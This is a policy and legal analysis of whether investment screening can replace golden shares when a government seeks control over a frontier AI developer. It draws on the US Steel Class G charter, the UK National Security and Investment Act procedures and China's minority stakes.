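# Investment screening as a substitute for golden shares in state control of a frontier AI developer

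## What a state may want to control in an AI company, and the two legal routes to it

A government that wants a say over a strategically important company has two main legal routes, golden shares and investment screening. A golden share, often a single share and usually without economic value, gives a government fixed vetoes or appointment rights in a company. Under an investment screening law, a government reviews acquisitions or investments and may clear them, attach conditions or block them. Some governments use both. The UK has had a general screening law since 2021 and still took a golden share in Royal Mail in April 2025, when the Czech-based EP Group bought the postal company (Caixin Global, *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook*, 2026).

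Officials now face the same choice for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they have few precedents. Most golden shares have been in utilities, telecoms, defence and heavy industry, although the Chinese government acquired them in Alibaba and Tencent in 2023, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing that the European Corporate Governance Institute prepared for a March 2026 meeting. Under investment screening, a new EU regulation obliges every member state to require prior authorisation when a foreign investor targets a company that produces, researches or develops certain AI technologies, as Baker McKenzie's *European Union Council Backs Major Reform of Investment Screening* (2026) explains. Member states have 18 months to comply, according to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment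 screening framework* (2026).

### Golden shares and reserved powers

Golden shares spread in the 1980s and 1990s, when European governments were selling utilities, telephone companies and defence manufacturers and wanted to keep some influence over them. The British government under Margaret Thatcher often kept a single share, which could carry a veto over mergers, a right to appoint directors or a right to block changes in the company's structure. France, Italy, Spain and several other countries adopted their own versions.

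A golden share matters for its reserved powers, which bar a company from taking certain decisions without the consent of a named holder, here the state. The economics consultancy Oxera (2018) points out that the share's nominal value is irrelevant to these rights, and that a government can have them without owning any share.

A golden share gives control without ownership. Bortolotti and Faccio (2008), in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, found that many governments had sold equity in state companies without giving up control in proportion. Some kept control through pyramids of holding companies or shares with extra votes, others through golden shares. The US government's holding in the chipmaker Intel, by contrast, gives it ownership without control. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion of grants into a 10 percent stake and took no board seats, as the newsletter writer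 betterthanrandom describes in *Wind of change*. A shareholding without board seats, special information rights or influence over decisions is called a passive stake.

American debate about AI often confuses golden shares with ordinary government equity stakes. *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, from the American Action Forum, and *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, from R Street, both use "golden share" for government equity stakes in general, and the proposals they attack are of that general kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly floated the idea that leading AI companies give US public funds 5 percent of their equity (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A Senate bill from Bernie Sanders would claim 50 percent (Wu 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*). Neither is a golden share in the strict sense, which gives the state a list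 of reserved powers. Five percent of the votes normally can't block a decision, and 50 percent would give the state influence through its votes and board seats, without the need for reserved powers.

### Investment screening and trigger events

EU law defined screening in 2019 as a procedure to "assess, investigate, authorise, condition, prohibit or unwind foreign direct investments" (quoted in EconPol 2021). Unwinding a deal means reversing it after it has closed. By the end of 2024, 24 of the 27 member states had a screening law, and that year they notified 477 investments to the EU's cooperation system, by ECGI's count.

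The OECD's *Managing security implications of international investment* lists sabotage of infrastructure, foreign intelligence activity and unlawful transfers of technology among the reasons governments give for screening investment. Most deals are approved without conditions. In 2022 the UK gave unconditional approval to 98 percent of the transactions it scrutinised, and Italy to 92 percent. France attached conditions to 44 percent in 2023. The OECD cautions that the laws differ too much for a direct comparison, so the French figure does not necessarily mean that France would treat the same deal more strictly.

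A state can use a screening power only after a trigger event, such as a share purchase or a board resolution. Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a trigger event occurs when a person gains control of a qualifying entity or a qualifying asset, so buying an asset can count as well as buying a company. Triggers vary from country to country. Italy's golden power is a statutory power to veto or set conditions on transactions and some company resolutions in strategic sectors, and the state needs no shares to use it.

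### A standing right compared with a power that depends on an event

If the founders of an AI developer own every share and never sell, a screening law that covers only acquisitions gives the state nothing to review, possibly for decades. A golden share gives the state its vetoes from the first day, and they stay in force whoever owns the rest of the company.

Suppose that a foreign fund offers to buy 30 percent of the company. If the purchase meets the legal test in a screening law, officials can examine it, question the parties and set conditions to address a danger that nobody foresaw when the company was founded. A golden share helps against the fund only if its reserved powers cover share purchases. A golden share is therefore limited by its list of reserved powers, and a screening law by its list of trigger events. Much of the drafting work, and most of the disputes, concern those two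 lists.

Screening can have lasting effects, because the conditions on a clearance still bind the parties after the deal closes. An unsigned article in the Harvard Law Review, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, compares such conditions with a golden share's veto in American practice. The usual agreements with CFIUS, the committee of federal agencies that reviews foreign investment for national security risk, set fixed rules on what a company may and may not do. A golden share leaves the question open until it arises, and the company can then try to persuade the government not to use its veto. The article counts this flexibility as an advantage, and adds that a golden share puts the company in a position like that of an agent who owes loyalty to the government as stockholder. Investors have reason to see it differently, since they cannot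 price a veto whose use depends on a future government's wishes. ECGI lists that uncertainty among the costs of the revival of golden shares, and the Harvard article concedes that the prospect of continuing government involvement may deter some acquisitions.

The two routes can also overlap. The US government obtained its golden share in US Steel as a condition of clearing a foreign takeover. In 2025 the shipbuilder Austal agreed to give the Australian government standing information and veto rights over its defence shipbuilding subsidiary, plus a call option (a right to buy) that the government can exercise if control changes.

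The idea that investment screening can replace golden shares comes from Europe's experience with privatised companies. Political scientist Benjamin Werner found that governments gave up golden shares more readily where another mechanism already protected the same interest, according to an ECGI summary of his research. France could abandon its golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine because it already screened foreign investment in energy. Whether screening could also replace a golden share in an AI developer depends on what the state wants to protect, and an AI developer has unusual assets.

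### Model weights, people and the contrast with a steelworks

A steelworks is tied to its site because its machinery is expensive to move. A government that prevents it from closing keeps the furnaces and, at least for a time, the jobs. A foreign buyer who wants the output has to keep the plant running.

A frontier AI developer's main assets are its people and its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. According to the policy institute RAND (2024), a competitor who wants to reproduce the weights from scratch needs computing power, data and research, as the developer did, but somebody who obtains a copy needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure fixed before training, which the weights may themselves reveal. RAND's cost figures are out of date but show the scale of the difference. Training OpenAI's GPT-4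 reportedly cost $78 million, while processing a thousand tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, cost less than half a cent.

The model files run to terabytes, which makes their theft easier to detect than the theft of a short document. But copying them leaves the originals in place, and no court order can reliably recover every copy. By 2024, RAND could point to at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly.

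The know-how is harder still to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers, with the methods for building better models, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. These methods are also very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, improvements in method halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A researcher who changes employer takes some of this know-how along without copying any files.

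Like a steelmaker, a frontier AI developer depends on physical facilities. Training a model and serving it to millions of users both take data centres full of advanced chips. Those buildings stand on some country's territory, and a government can find them. But most of what made the developer valuable can leave while its offices and owners stay the same, which could hardly happen to a steelmaker.

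### Eight decisions that a state might want to influence

An official comparing the two instruments needs concrete decisions to test them on. These eight cover the main ways that control of a frontier developer, or of what it has built, can shift.

1. *Takeover by a foreign buyer.* The new owner could direct the research, read the company's secrets and choose its customers, and the owner's home government might put pressure on it to do so.

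2. *Takeover by a domestic buyer.* No foreign government gains, but only a small number of firms build frontier AI, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. A merger between two of them would leave the state with fewer suppliers and concentrate a powerful technology in fewer hands. Concentration worries people even where the state itself is behind it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which sets out a possible US-led public-private project, acknowledges that the plan could reduce perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one.

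3. *A small foreign stake.* A passive stake brings in money and little else. The concern is what may come with it: a board seat, early sight of research plans, or a developer's dependence on the same investor for its next round of funds.

4. *Transfer or licensing of model weights.* One copy hands over the capability while the ownership of the company stays the same. US developers have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access through their own servers, as Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, describes, so a sale or licence of the weights would be a marked change.

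5. *A rival hiring the staff and licensing the technology.* The developer survives as a legal entity, and its shareholders may even do well out of the licence fee. The team and the know-how are then at work for somebody else, who has bought no shares.

6. *Moving headquarters or training abroad.* The seat of the company affects which courts and regulators can reach it. The place of training decides whose territory holds the chips and, at least for a while, the new weights. The US government treats location as a security matter in its own right: in November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop companies from getting round its chip restrictions through remote access to data centres in third countries.

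7. *Changing the chief executive or the charter.* The chief executive has a large part in deciding how far the company cooperates with the government and how much risk it accepts. The charter determines who can remove that person, and it may commit the company to a public purpose that a later board would like to drop.

8. *Releasing or withholding a model.* A state may want to delay a model that could help attackers break into computer networks. In summer 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to slow the rollout of GPT-5.6 for a reason of this kind, according to the newsletter writer scenarica, in *The Shareholder's Brake*. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses control of them, a point that Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes about open models generally. Or the state may want the opposite and seek access to a model that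 the developer would rather hold back. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and expects governments to take a harder line once they regard a model as indispensable.

### Keeping others out and having control oneself

The items on that list serve two aims. One is to deny control to others, so that no hostile or unwanted party can run the company or obtain what it has made. The other is to exercise control, so that the state itself can stop or direct what the company does.

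A state can keep all foreign owners out of an AI company and have no control over what the company does. A developer whose shareholders are all citizens of its home country may still publish its weights, dismiss its chief executive or refuse to work with the defence ministry. A government might also be able to veto every model release by a company that is 40 percent foreign-owned.

When a foreign investor seeks to take over the company or buy a small stake, the state mostly wants to deny that investor influence. The state wants to exercise control itself over model releases and the choice of chief executive, because the people who make those decisions may be loyal citizens with whom the government disagrees. Either aim can apply to the other decisions. A state may object to a licence for the weights because of who the customer is, or because it wants no licence at all. It may object to a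 domestic merger because it distrusts the buyer, or because it wants to influence how the whole industry develops.

Control also comes in degrees. A right to refuse consent lets the state stop a release, but the state needs a power to give orders if it wants to make a company release a model or hand over one it has decided to keep to itself. A right to appoint one director falls between the two, since it gives the state information and a voice on the board but usually not a majority. An official who asks for "control" without specifying which kind may get a veto when the state needed access.

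The strongest objections to state involvement concern how a government would use its control. R Street argues that AI differs from cars or steel because people rely on its output to form beliefs, so a government with influence over a developer could slant what the public reads. American Action Forum worries that officials on the boards of rival developers would steer the whole industry and weaken competition. Both objections are to equity stakes and the influence that comes with them, and they apply much less to a government that can only block a foreign buyer.

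## Writing and obtaining a golden share: the US Steel charter

The US government's golden share in US Steel, issued in June 2025, is a useful model for drafting one because the company filed its new charter with the securities regulator. The share came out of a dispute over a takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel, which agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion, including debt. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025, after CFIUS had failed to agree on a remedy. President Trump ordered a new review in April. His order of 13 June, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, kept the ban unless the companies signed a national security agreement and complied with it. Such an agreement is a contract in which the parties to a deal accept conditions in return for US government clearance.

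The deal closed on 18 June, and US Steel issued the government one share of a new class, Class G preferred stock. The government can't transfer the share, receives no dividends from it and has no votes beyond its special rights (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). Specialists disagree about whether this counts as a shareholding. Antonia Tzinova, a national security lawyer, told S&P Global (2025) that the government "literally owns equity, even if it's nominal". Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who studies investment screening, said on the radio station WTJX (2025) that it appeared to hold no equity stake, only special governance rights. The label matters little to a drafter, who has to decide which acts need consent, who gives it, whether a director comes with the share, which document holds the rights and when they end.

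### The acts that need consent

The drafter of a golden share can reserve decisions in general terms, such as anything that affects national security, or write a closed list. US Steel's charter has a closed list, which responds to CFIUS's fear under Biden that Nippon, with plants in many countries, might one day cut American steelmaking capacity for reasons of its own (Joseloff 2025, *Following de novo CFIUS review, U.S. government approves Nippon Steel's proposed acquisition*).

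The table combines the summary by Friedman and colleagues with two accounts of the filed charter, one from S&P Global and one from CNBC, reprinted by Newsio as *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025).

| Act that needs consent | Threshold or exception | Veto ends |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal seat out of the US | None | No date |
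| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City works in Illinois | Temporary idling and acts of God excepted | June 2027 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | Same exceptions | June 2035 |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | None | 2030 |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying the promised investment | $10.8 billion | No date |
| Moving production or jobs out of the US | None | No date |
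| Buying a competing business in the US | Material acquisitions only | No date |
| Changing where the company gets its raw materials and steel | Material changes only; exceptions for inadequate supply and for imports that speed up technology transfer | No date |
| Selling at low spot prices | Average below 85 percent of a six-month market index | No date |

The thresholds largely determine how restrictive the charter is. Without the word "material", for example, the company would need the president's permission to buy a small parts supplier. Some provisions look stricter than they are. Ali Oktay, a steel analyst at S&P Global, points out that the price floor hardly constrains the company, because it sells much of its steel at fixed prices and already ties its market-based sales to indices. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of $14 billion in near-term investment, but the charter contains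 $10.8 billion. A government that wants to enforce an investment promise needs to put the full figure in the text.

The reported items cover sites, wages, prices and purchases, but not licensing the company's technology or losing its engineers, which matter far more in an AI company. Those acts are also harder to define. It is easy to tell when a furnace has been shut down, but a clause on "transferring model weights" must specify whether it covers a copy on a rented server abroad, a smaller model trained on the original's outputs, or an engineer in a foreign office with access to the files. The company could evade a definition that is too narrow, while one that is too wide would require officials to approve routine engineering work every week.

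### Who gives consent

Most golden shares belong to a ministry or to the state, but US Steel's charter names a person. While "Donald J. Trump is serving as President", the listed acts need written consent from him or someone he designates, according to the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025). At any other time, consent comes from the Treasury and Commerce departments, as the agencies that monitor the agreement for CFIUS.

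The White House told the Associated Press that the share belonged to "whoever the president is". A White House official told CNBC that later presidents could choose a designee or take over the veto themselves. The published wording does not provide for that, although a later president could presumably direct the Treasury and Commerce departments. The wording also has no provision for disagreement between the two departments. A drafter can avoid both problems by naming one office and letting its holder delegate.

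The charter also limits who may act for Trump. According to S&P Global, it excludes anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had campaigned to replace US Steel's chief executive and board. Without such an exclusion, a rival or an activist investor close to the president could decide what the company may do. A frontier AI developer would have good reason to ask for the same protection, since people who advise governments on AI often have interests in competing laboratories.

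Trump delegated the consent rights within months. In a November 2025 letter to the company's general counsel, Trump (2025) designated William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, to exercise them for as long as Kimmitt remained a government employee, unless Trump directed otherwise.

### The government's director

The Class G share also gives the government the right to appoint and remove one director. In the same letter, Trump chose David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator. The charter calls this an independent director. Shapiro is independent of Nippon, but as a serving government lawyer he is hardly independent of the government.

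The board seat is useful mainly because the director can learn of company plans, such as shrinking a plant, long before anyone asks for consent. Without such a source of information, the holder of a veto depends on the company to report its plans or on the press to discover them.

The deal's other terms reinforce the seat. Friedman and colleagues list a board with a majority of US citizens, a US citizen as chief executive, and two more independent directors whom Nippon may appoint only if CFIUS doesn't object. Three independent directors form a security committee that reports to both the board and the government. The reporting line to the government matters because company law normally requires directors to keep the company's confidences, and directors who pass on plans without authority may breach their duty. An AI developer's version of the clause would have to state whether the government's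 director may see training plans, safety test results and reports of security incidents, and which officials may hear of them.

CFIUS had asked for rights over boards before. According to Joseloff, it used to approve or reject the parties' own candidates, whereas the Class G share lets the government choose the director itself.

### Charter, contract or statute

The government's rights are set out in the public charter and in a national security agreement that remains confidential. Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel's Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026) therefore relies largely on company statements to describe the agreement. In the week of closing, the United Steelworkers union, whose members' jobs the deal is supposed to protect, told Bloomberg Government that it still lacked information about key parts of the arrangement (*Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor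 Relations*, 2025).

The two documents differ most in what happens when the company disobeys. If it breaches an ordinary national security agreement, the government can impose fines and pursue other remedies after the fact. Under the charter, an act taken without a required consent is "null and void ab initio, ultra vires" (void from the beginning and beyond the company's powers), according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*. Because the charter is public, a potential buyer of a plant can also learn beforehand that the company needs permission to sell.

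For a steelworks this is strong protection, because a court can void the sale and the plant will still be there. It protects model weights less well, because nobody can reliably recall copies once they have been transferred. An AI charter would therefore need controls that apply before a transfer, such as requiring the government to approve each new location where the company stores the weights. Even for US Steel, Bauerle Danzman (2025) judged Washington's enforcement options relatively weak in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*.

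Charters also change, so a drafter should require the government's consent to any amendment of the golden share clause. Otherwise, the shareholders may be able to vote it away. The version of US Steel's certificate filed in June 2025 was the fifth restatement, and by November Trump's letter cited a sixth. *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025) notes that the share is in US Steel and gives Washington no say over Nippon's operations elsewhere. If an AI developer keeps its weights in one subsidiary and employs its researchers in another, a share in the wrong one would give the government very little control.

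A statute avoids these problems, because shareholders can't amend it and it can cover every company in a group. But a legislature has to pass it, and a later one can repeal it. It is also a general rule, which is harder to fit to one company's corporate structure.

### When the rights end

Nippon reportedly wanted the share to lapse after three or four years, and Washington insisted on permanence. The share is perpetual, but several of its vetoes expire. The veto over Granite City ends in June 2027, the one over pay in 2030 and the one over the remaining plants in 2035. After that the government will still be able to stop the company from changing its name or moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, and to appoint a director. It will no longer be able to stop a plant closure, the power the administration advertised most, unless moving the work abroad triggers a different veto.

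The government has already used the Granite City item. In September 2025 US Steel announced it would close the works, which employed about 800 people, and reversed course after Lutnick told the chief executive that the administration would use its veto, Fortune (2025) reported. In December the company decided to restart an idle blast furnace there.

A government with a golden share in an AI developer could keep the share permanent and require both sides to renegotiate its list of dangerous capabilities or protected facilities at fixed dates, with the old list in force until they agree. A permanent list could be out of date within two years, and a share that lapsed after four would end just as the technology became more important. Under fixed renegotiation dates, investors would know when the terms might change, though not how.

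### How a state obtains the share

A state can obtain a golden share most simply when it privatises a company. It writes the share into the charter and then sells the other shares, so buyers can allow for the vetoes in the price they offer. Friedman and colleagues cite the British share in BAE Systems and the French share in Thales, both defence companies, as examples. European court rulings have since restricted the practice. This method does not work for an AI developer that has always been private unless the state first buys or expropriates it.

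A government can also demand a golden share as a condition of clearing a deal, as Washington did with US Steel. It has bargaining power because it can block the deal. Nippon had made large concessions before Trump took office. According to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, a term sheet that Nippon sent to CFIUS in September 2024 promised a board with an American majority and three independent American directors. The companies added the golden share to these concessions when they faced a permanent ban.

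In the US Steel deal, the government used the bargaining power it had under the screening law to turn a decision about one takeover into a lasting right. A state with a good screening law may acquire golden shares this way, one deal after another, but it has to wait for deals that the law covers.

A state can buy a golden share from any company willing to grant one. The US government bought a stake in Intel, and the Defense Department became the largest shareholder in the rare earths miner MP Materials. These were ordinary stakes, but investors can also obtain reserved powers, as venture capital funds routinely do when they invest in return for a veto over a sale of the company or the issue of new shares. A state could offer an AI developer capital, computing power or a long government contract in return for similar powers, though the developer could decline.

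Finally, a legislature can impose the right by statute, with or without a share. This requires a majority but not a deal or the company's agreement, and owners who have received nothing in return may challenge the statute as unconstitutional. A statute is the only one of these routes still open if a developer's owners are all domestic, no sale is pending and the founders don't want public money.

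### China's one percent stakes

Chinese authorities have obtained stakes in technology companies by combining purchase with regulatory pressure. A state-backed fund buys about 1 percent of a company, often an operating subsidiary, and receives a board seat. Fortune (2025) lists the social media company Weibo and the video platform Kuaishou among the targets, and reports similar stakes in units of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In 2021 the state reportedly took 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance that holds licences for the group's Chinese apps, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

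A 1 percent stake carries too few votes to decide anything, but it gives the state a legal basis for being present when the company makes decisions. The state's director has influence because the state also issues the licences the company needs to operate. Whether the state also holds formal vetoes depends on each company's articles, and the terms are rarely public. The US Steel share is nearly the reverse, with no economic interest and a published list of vetoes.

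The Chinese model's influence would be difficult to reproduce in a country where a company can take the regulator to court and win, even though its formal structure would be easy to copy. The choice of subsidiary is the more useful lesson. The state took its board seat in the subsidiary that held the licences, and foreign investors in the listed parent kept their shares.

### Objections to the Class G share

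Critics doubt that the president had the authority to demand the share. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the law under which CFIUS works, does not mention government shares. The law firm Freshfields considers the questions of due process and presidential power unresolved. Cooley and colleagues warn that the precedent lets CFIUS "effectively nationalize" any American business with a conceivable link to national or economic security.

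*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review article, gives the fullest reply, and on its reading the share is safe. The statute allows the government to negotiate or impose "any agreement or condition" that resolves the security concern, and courts may not review the president's finding that a threat exists. In *Ralls*, the one binding decision on the limits of Section 721, a federal appeals court required the government to tell the parties what it was doing, show them the unclassified evidence and let them respond. If the government failed to do this, courts would usually require a new procedure and leave the power itself intact.

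The argument is convincing about what a court would do, but less convincing about what Congress intended. It is hard to see how a ban on renaming US Steel resolves a threat to national security, and the clause would survive mainly because the executive branch defines the threat. The Harvard article also relies on the fact that none of the terms affects a constitutional right of the company. An AI developer might be in a different position, because it could argue that publishing a model or its weights is speech, and that the government may not require it to give up that right as a condition of approving a merger.

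Another complaint is that the share gives one man control. David McCall, the president of the United Steelworkers, said that Trump "has assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation". Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who once served on CFIUS, called the president's direct role unprecedented but suggested it might be largely for appearances, since Treasury and Commerce answer to the president anyway. A president can pressure a company even without a consent clause. In November 2026 Trump forced Nvidia's board to restore Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026).

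Heifetz is right about the chain of command, but a charter right still adds something to informal pressure. A board can refuse an informal request and accept the political consequences, but a veto makes its decision void. When a department holds the consent right, officials can at least object and a later inquiry can read the files. Other governments can easily get these safeguards by giving the right to an office, requiring written reasons and reporting each use to the legislature.

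Jim Secreto, a former Treasury and Commerce official, called the golden share approach "both risky and unprecedented" and said that Washington would protest if Beijing demanded the same of an American investor. Friedman and colleagues point out that the administration's own investment policy had directed CFIUS to stop using open-ended conditions. Cooley and colleagues add that Trump's order kept the clause that had allowed him to reopen Biden's decision, so a later president could reopen Trump's.

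Defenders answer that the terms are less novel than they look. David Plotinsky, formerly the acting head of the Justice Department's foreign investment section, told S&P Global that they were "not that different from what CFIUS often does", and the committee's 2023 report to Congress lists similar measures, including government-approved directors and guarantees of supply. The Harvard article adds that a company must consent. That consent is weak when the alternative is a ban, but Nippon did go ahead, at about the price it had agreed in 2023 and with some $11 billion of investment on top. Nippon was a determined buyer, though, and its decision doesn't show how many others will now stay away.

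The cost to the company is easier to trace. Before the takeover, US Steel had been shifting money from its old blast furnace mills to mini mills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces and need fewer workers. In 2024 it put 72 percent of its capital spending into mini mills. The commitments to Washington favor the older mills. Nippon had not publicly considered restarting the Granite City furnace when it bought the company, and the Congressional Research Service notes that money spent keeping old plants open may not be available for newer technology.

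## The UK National Security and Investment Act, step by step

The British government can respond to a takeover with an order that binds the buyer and the company for years, whereas Washington took a golden share in US Steel. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, in force since 4 January 2022, gives this power to the Secretary of State, in practice the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office. Louise Haigh has held that post since July 2026, according to *UK FDI*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

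Suppose an AI developer in London needs money and a large cloud computing company wants to invest. The Act treats the cloud company the same whether it is American, Emirati or British, because an "acquirer" is any person who gains control. CFIUS, by contrast, reviews foreign investors.

### Shareholding thresholds and material influence

Under the Act, the cloud company gains control of the developer when its percentage of the developer's shares or votes rises from 25 or less to more than 25, from 50 or less to more than 50, or from under 75 to 75 or more. It also gains control if it acquires enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the developer's affairs. The last case has no numerical threshold and covers any acquisition that enables the buyer "materially to influence the policy of the entity".

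Control in this sense can begin well below a quarter of the shares. A 15 percent stake with a board seat and a say over the research budget could be enough. The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), a list that officials update, includes orders on a 24.5 percent stake in BT and a 12.93 percent stake in Paragraf, which makes graphene electronics. A buyer may not need shares at all, because the Act covers any right or interest "in, or in relation to, the entity", which a contract can create.

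An investor who goes from 30 to 49 percent normally crosses no threshold, and one who already has material influence doesn't trigger that ground for review again by gaining more. If the government fears that a developer will become dependent on one investor, it has to act when the investor first arrives and set conditions that cover later purchases.

The Act also covers companies formed abroad if they carry on activities in the UK or supply goods or services to people there. An American developer with British subscribers meets that test, so its takeover by another American company could be a trigger event under the Act. A minister would probably hesitate to try to block such a takeover.

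### Source code, algorithms and other assets

Suppose instead that the cloud company wants only the technology. The Act covers assets including land, movable property and "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. Its examples of the last category are trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms, formulae, designs, plans and software. Model weights aren't listed, but they fit the description as well as source code does.

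A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how others use it, even if ownership does not change. A licence to run a copy of the weights should therefore fall under the Act, provided that the weights are connected to activities in the UK or to the supply of goods or services to people there.

The government has used the Act's powers over asset deals. The first deal it blocked, in July 2022, would have licensed the University of Manchester's know-how on vision sensors to a Chinese company. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office published a decision on the purchase of patent applications and know-how for a chip-making method from the University of Birmingham (Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property* (2026)). In the only deal the government prohibited in 2025–26, a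 Chinese company and a planned joint venture would have acquired assets of the graphene company Versarien.

The weakness is that nobody has to tell the government about an asset deal beforehand. Section 6 of the Act allows ministers to make regulations requiring prior approval for acquisitions of specified kinds of asset. A government worried about model weights could therefore add them without a new Act, but it would have to define them, which raises the same difficulties as drafting a golden share.

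### From notification to decision

Regulations list 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. If the developer falls into one, the cloud company must notify the government and wait for approval before it crosses a share or voting threshold, or gains enough votes to pass or block a resolution. It would need approval to buy 30 percent, but not to buy 15 percent if that brought only material influence. Either side could still send a voluntary notice to find out whether the government would intervene.

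The 30 percent purchase then goes through these stages:

1. The cloud company submits its notice and officials decide whether it is complete. The Act sets no fixed limit for this. In 2025–26 it took 11 working days on average, up from seven the year before, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26*, a law firm's review of the official figures.
2. Once officials accept the notice, the minister has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in, which means opening a full national security assessment.
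3. A call-in starts an assessment period of 30 working days. The minister can add 45 more on a reasonable belief that the deal carries a risk and needs further study. Any extension after that requires the acquirer's written agreement.
4. Before the period ends, the minister must either notify the parties that no further action will follow or make a final order, the binding decision that blocks or unwinds a deal or sets conditions on it.

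The review and assessment periods add up to 105 working days, or 21 weeks. In practice the process takes longer, because the clock stops while anyone is answering a formal demand for information. Clifford Chance gives a median of 122 working days, more than five months, from receipt of the notice for called-in deals that ended in a final order. That is a long time for a developer that needs the investment to pay for its next training run.

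If the cloud company closes the purchase without approval, it commits an offence and the purchase is void, so in law it doesn't own the shares. Anyone materially affected, such as the seller or a lender, can ask the minister to validate the deal afterwards. A minister who learns of such a deal has six months to validate it or call it in. Two of the nine final orders in 2025–26 began with requests for late validation, so asking late doesn't guarantee lenient treatment.

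### Calling in deals that nobody notified

The 15 percent purchase and the licence can both go ahead without notice to the government. The minister can still call them in on reasonably suspecting that a trigger event has happened or is being arranged and may create a risk to national security. For a completed deal, the minister must do this within six months of becoming aware of it and within five years of the event. The five-year limit doesn't apply if the buyer needed approval and never asked for it.

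The government may call in each trigger event only once, unless its decision rested on false or misleading information. In that case, the minister can revoke the decision and call the deal in again within six months of discovering the falsehood. Otherwise a cleared deal stays cleared, even if the buyer later proves more dangerous than expected. A golden share is better in this respect because its holder can respond to each new company decision.

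In 2025–26, officials called in 54 notified deals and only six unnotified ones, which they had found themselves. Yet just five of that year's nine final orders came from notified deals. Some orders concern deals from the year before, so the cohorts don't match exactly, but the deals officials find themselves seem much more likely to need an order. Much therefore depends on officials hearing about a transaction in time. A private licence for model weights might involve no press release or filing, and the licensee would have a copy from the first day.

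### Interim and final orders

The minister can make an interim order only after calling in a deal. The order can stop the parties from doing anything that would pre-empt the decision. For an AI developer, it could forbid the transfer of weights and source code or keep the buyer's engineers out of the building. This power suits an AI company better than any other in the Act, because it can apply before anyone copies the weights or code.

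To make a final order, the minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the trigger event creates a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider the order's terms necessary and proportionate for dealing with that risk. The parties have a right to make representations first and can seek judicial review. An order can impose almost any terms, including requiring or prohibiting actions and appointing someone to run or supervise part of a business. For example, when an American-linked buyer took over Oxford Nanoscience in 2025, the government required it to keep manufacturing in the UK and supplying from there, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI.

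A final order can go further than a golden share, which usually only lets the state veto decisions. But the order has to address a risk that arises from the acquisition. A minister who dislikes how the developer releases its models cannot use the arrival of a 30 percent investor to demand a veto over releases, unless the investor's influence is what makes the releases dangerous. A ban on changing the company's name, like US Steel's, would probably fail this test.

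An order lasts until its end date or until the minister revokes it, and the minister must keep it under review. Breaching an order is a criminal offence.

### Newport Wafer Fab: a forced sale

In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, bought the 86 percent of Newport Wafer Fab that it didn't already hold. The South Wales factory was Britain's largest chip plant. The Act was not yet in force, but Parliament had extended the call-in power to deals completed since 12 November 2020. If the government already knew about such a deal when the Act took effect, ministers had six months from that day to call it in.

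The government called in Nexperia's purchase of the factory in May 2022, some weeks before the deadline. In November it ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent, the whole stake it had bought the year before. It said it was worried that compound semiconductor work might return to the site, and that technology and know-how might then pass to the owner. The American company Vishay completed its purchase of the factory from Nexperia in March 2024 for about $177 million. The government made a final order on that sale too, which it lists as the acquisition of Neptune 6, the factory's holding company, by Vishay's subsidiary Siliconix.

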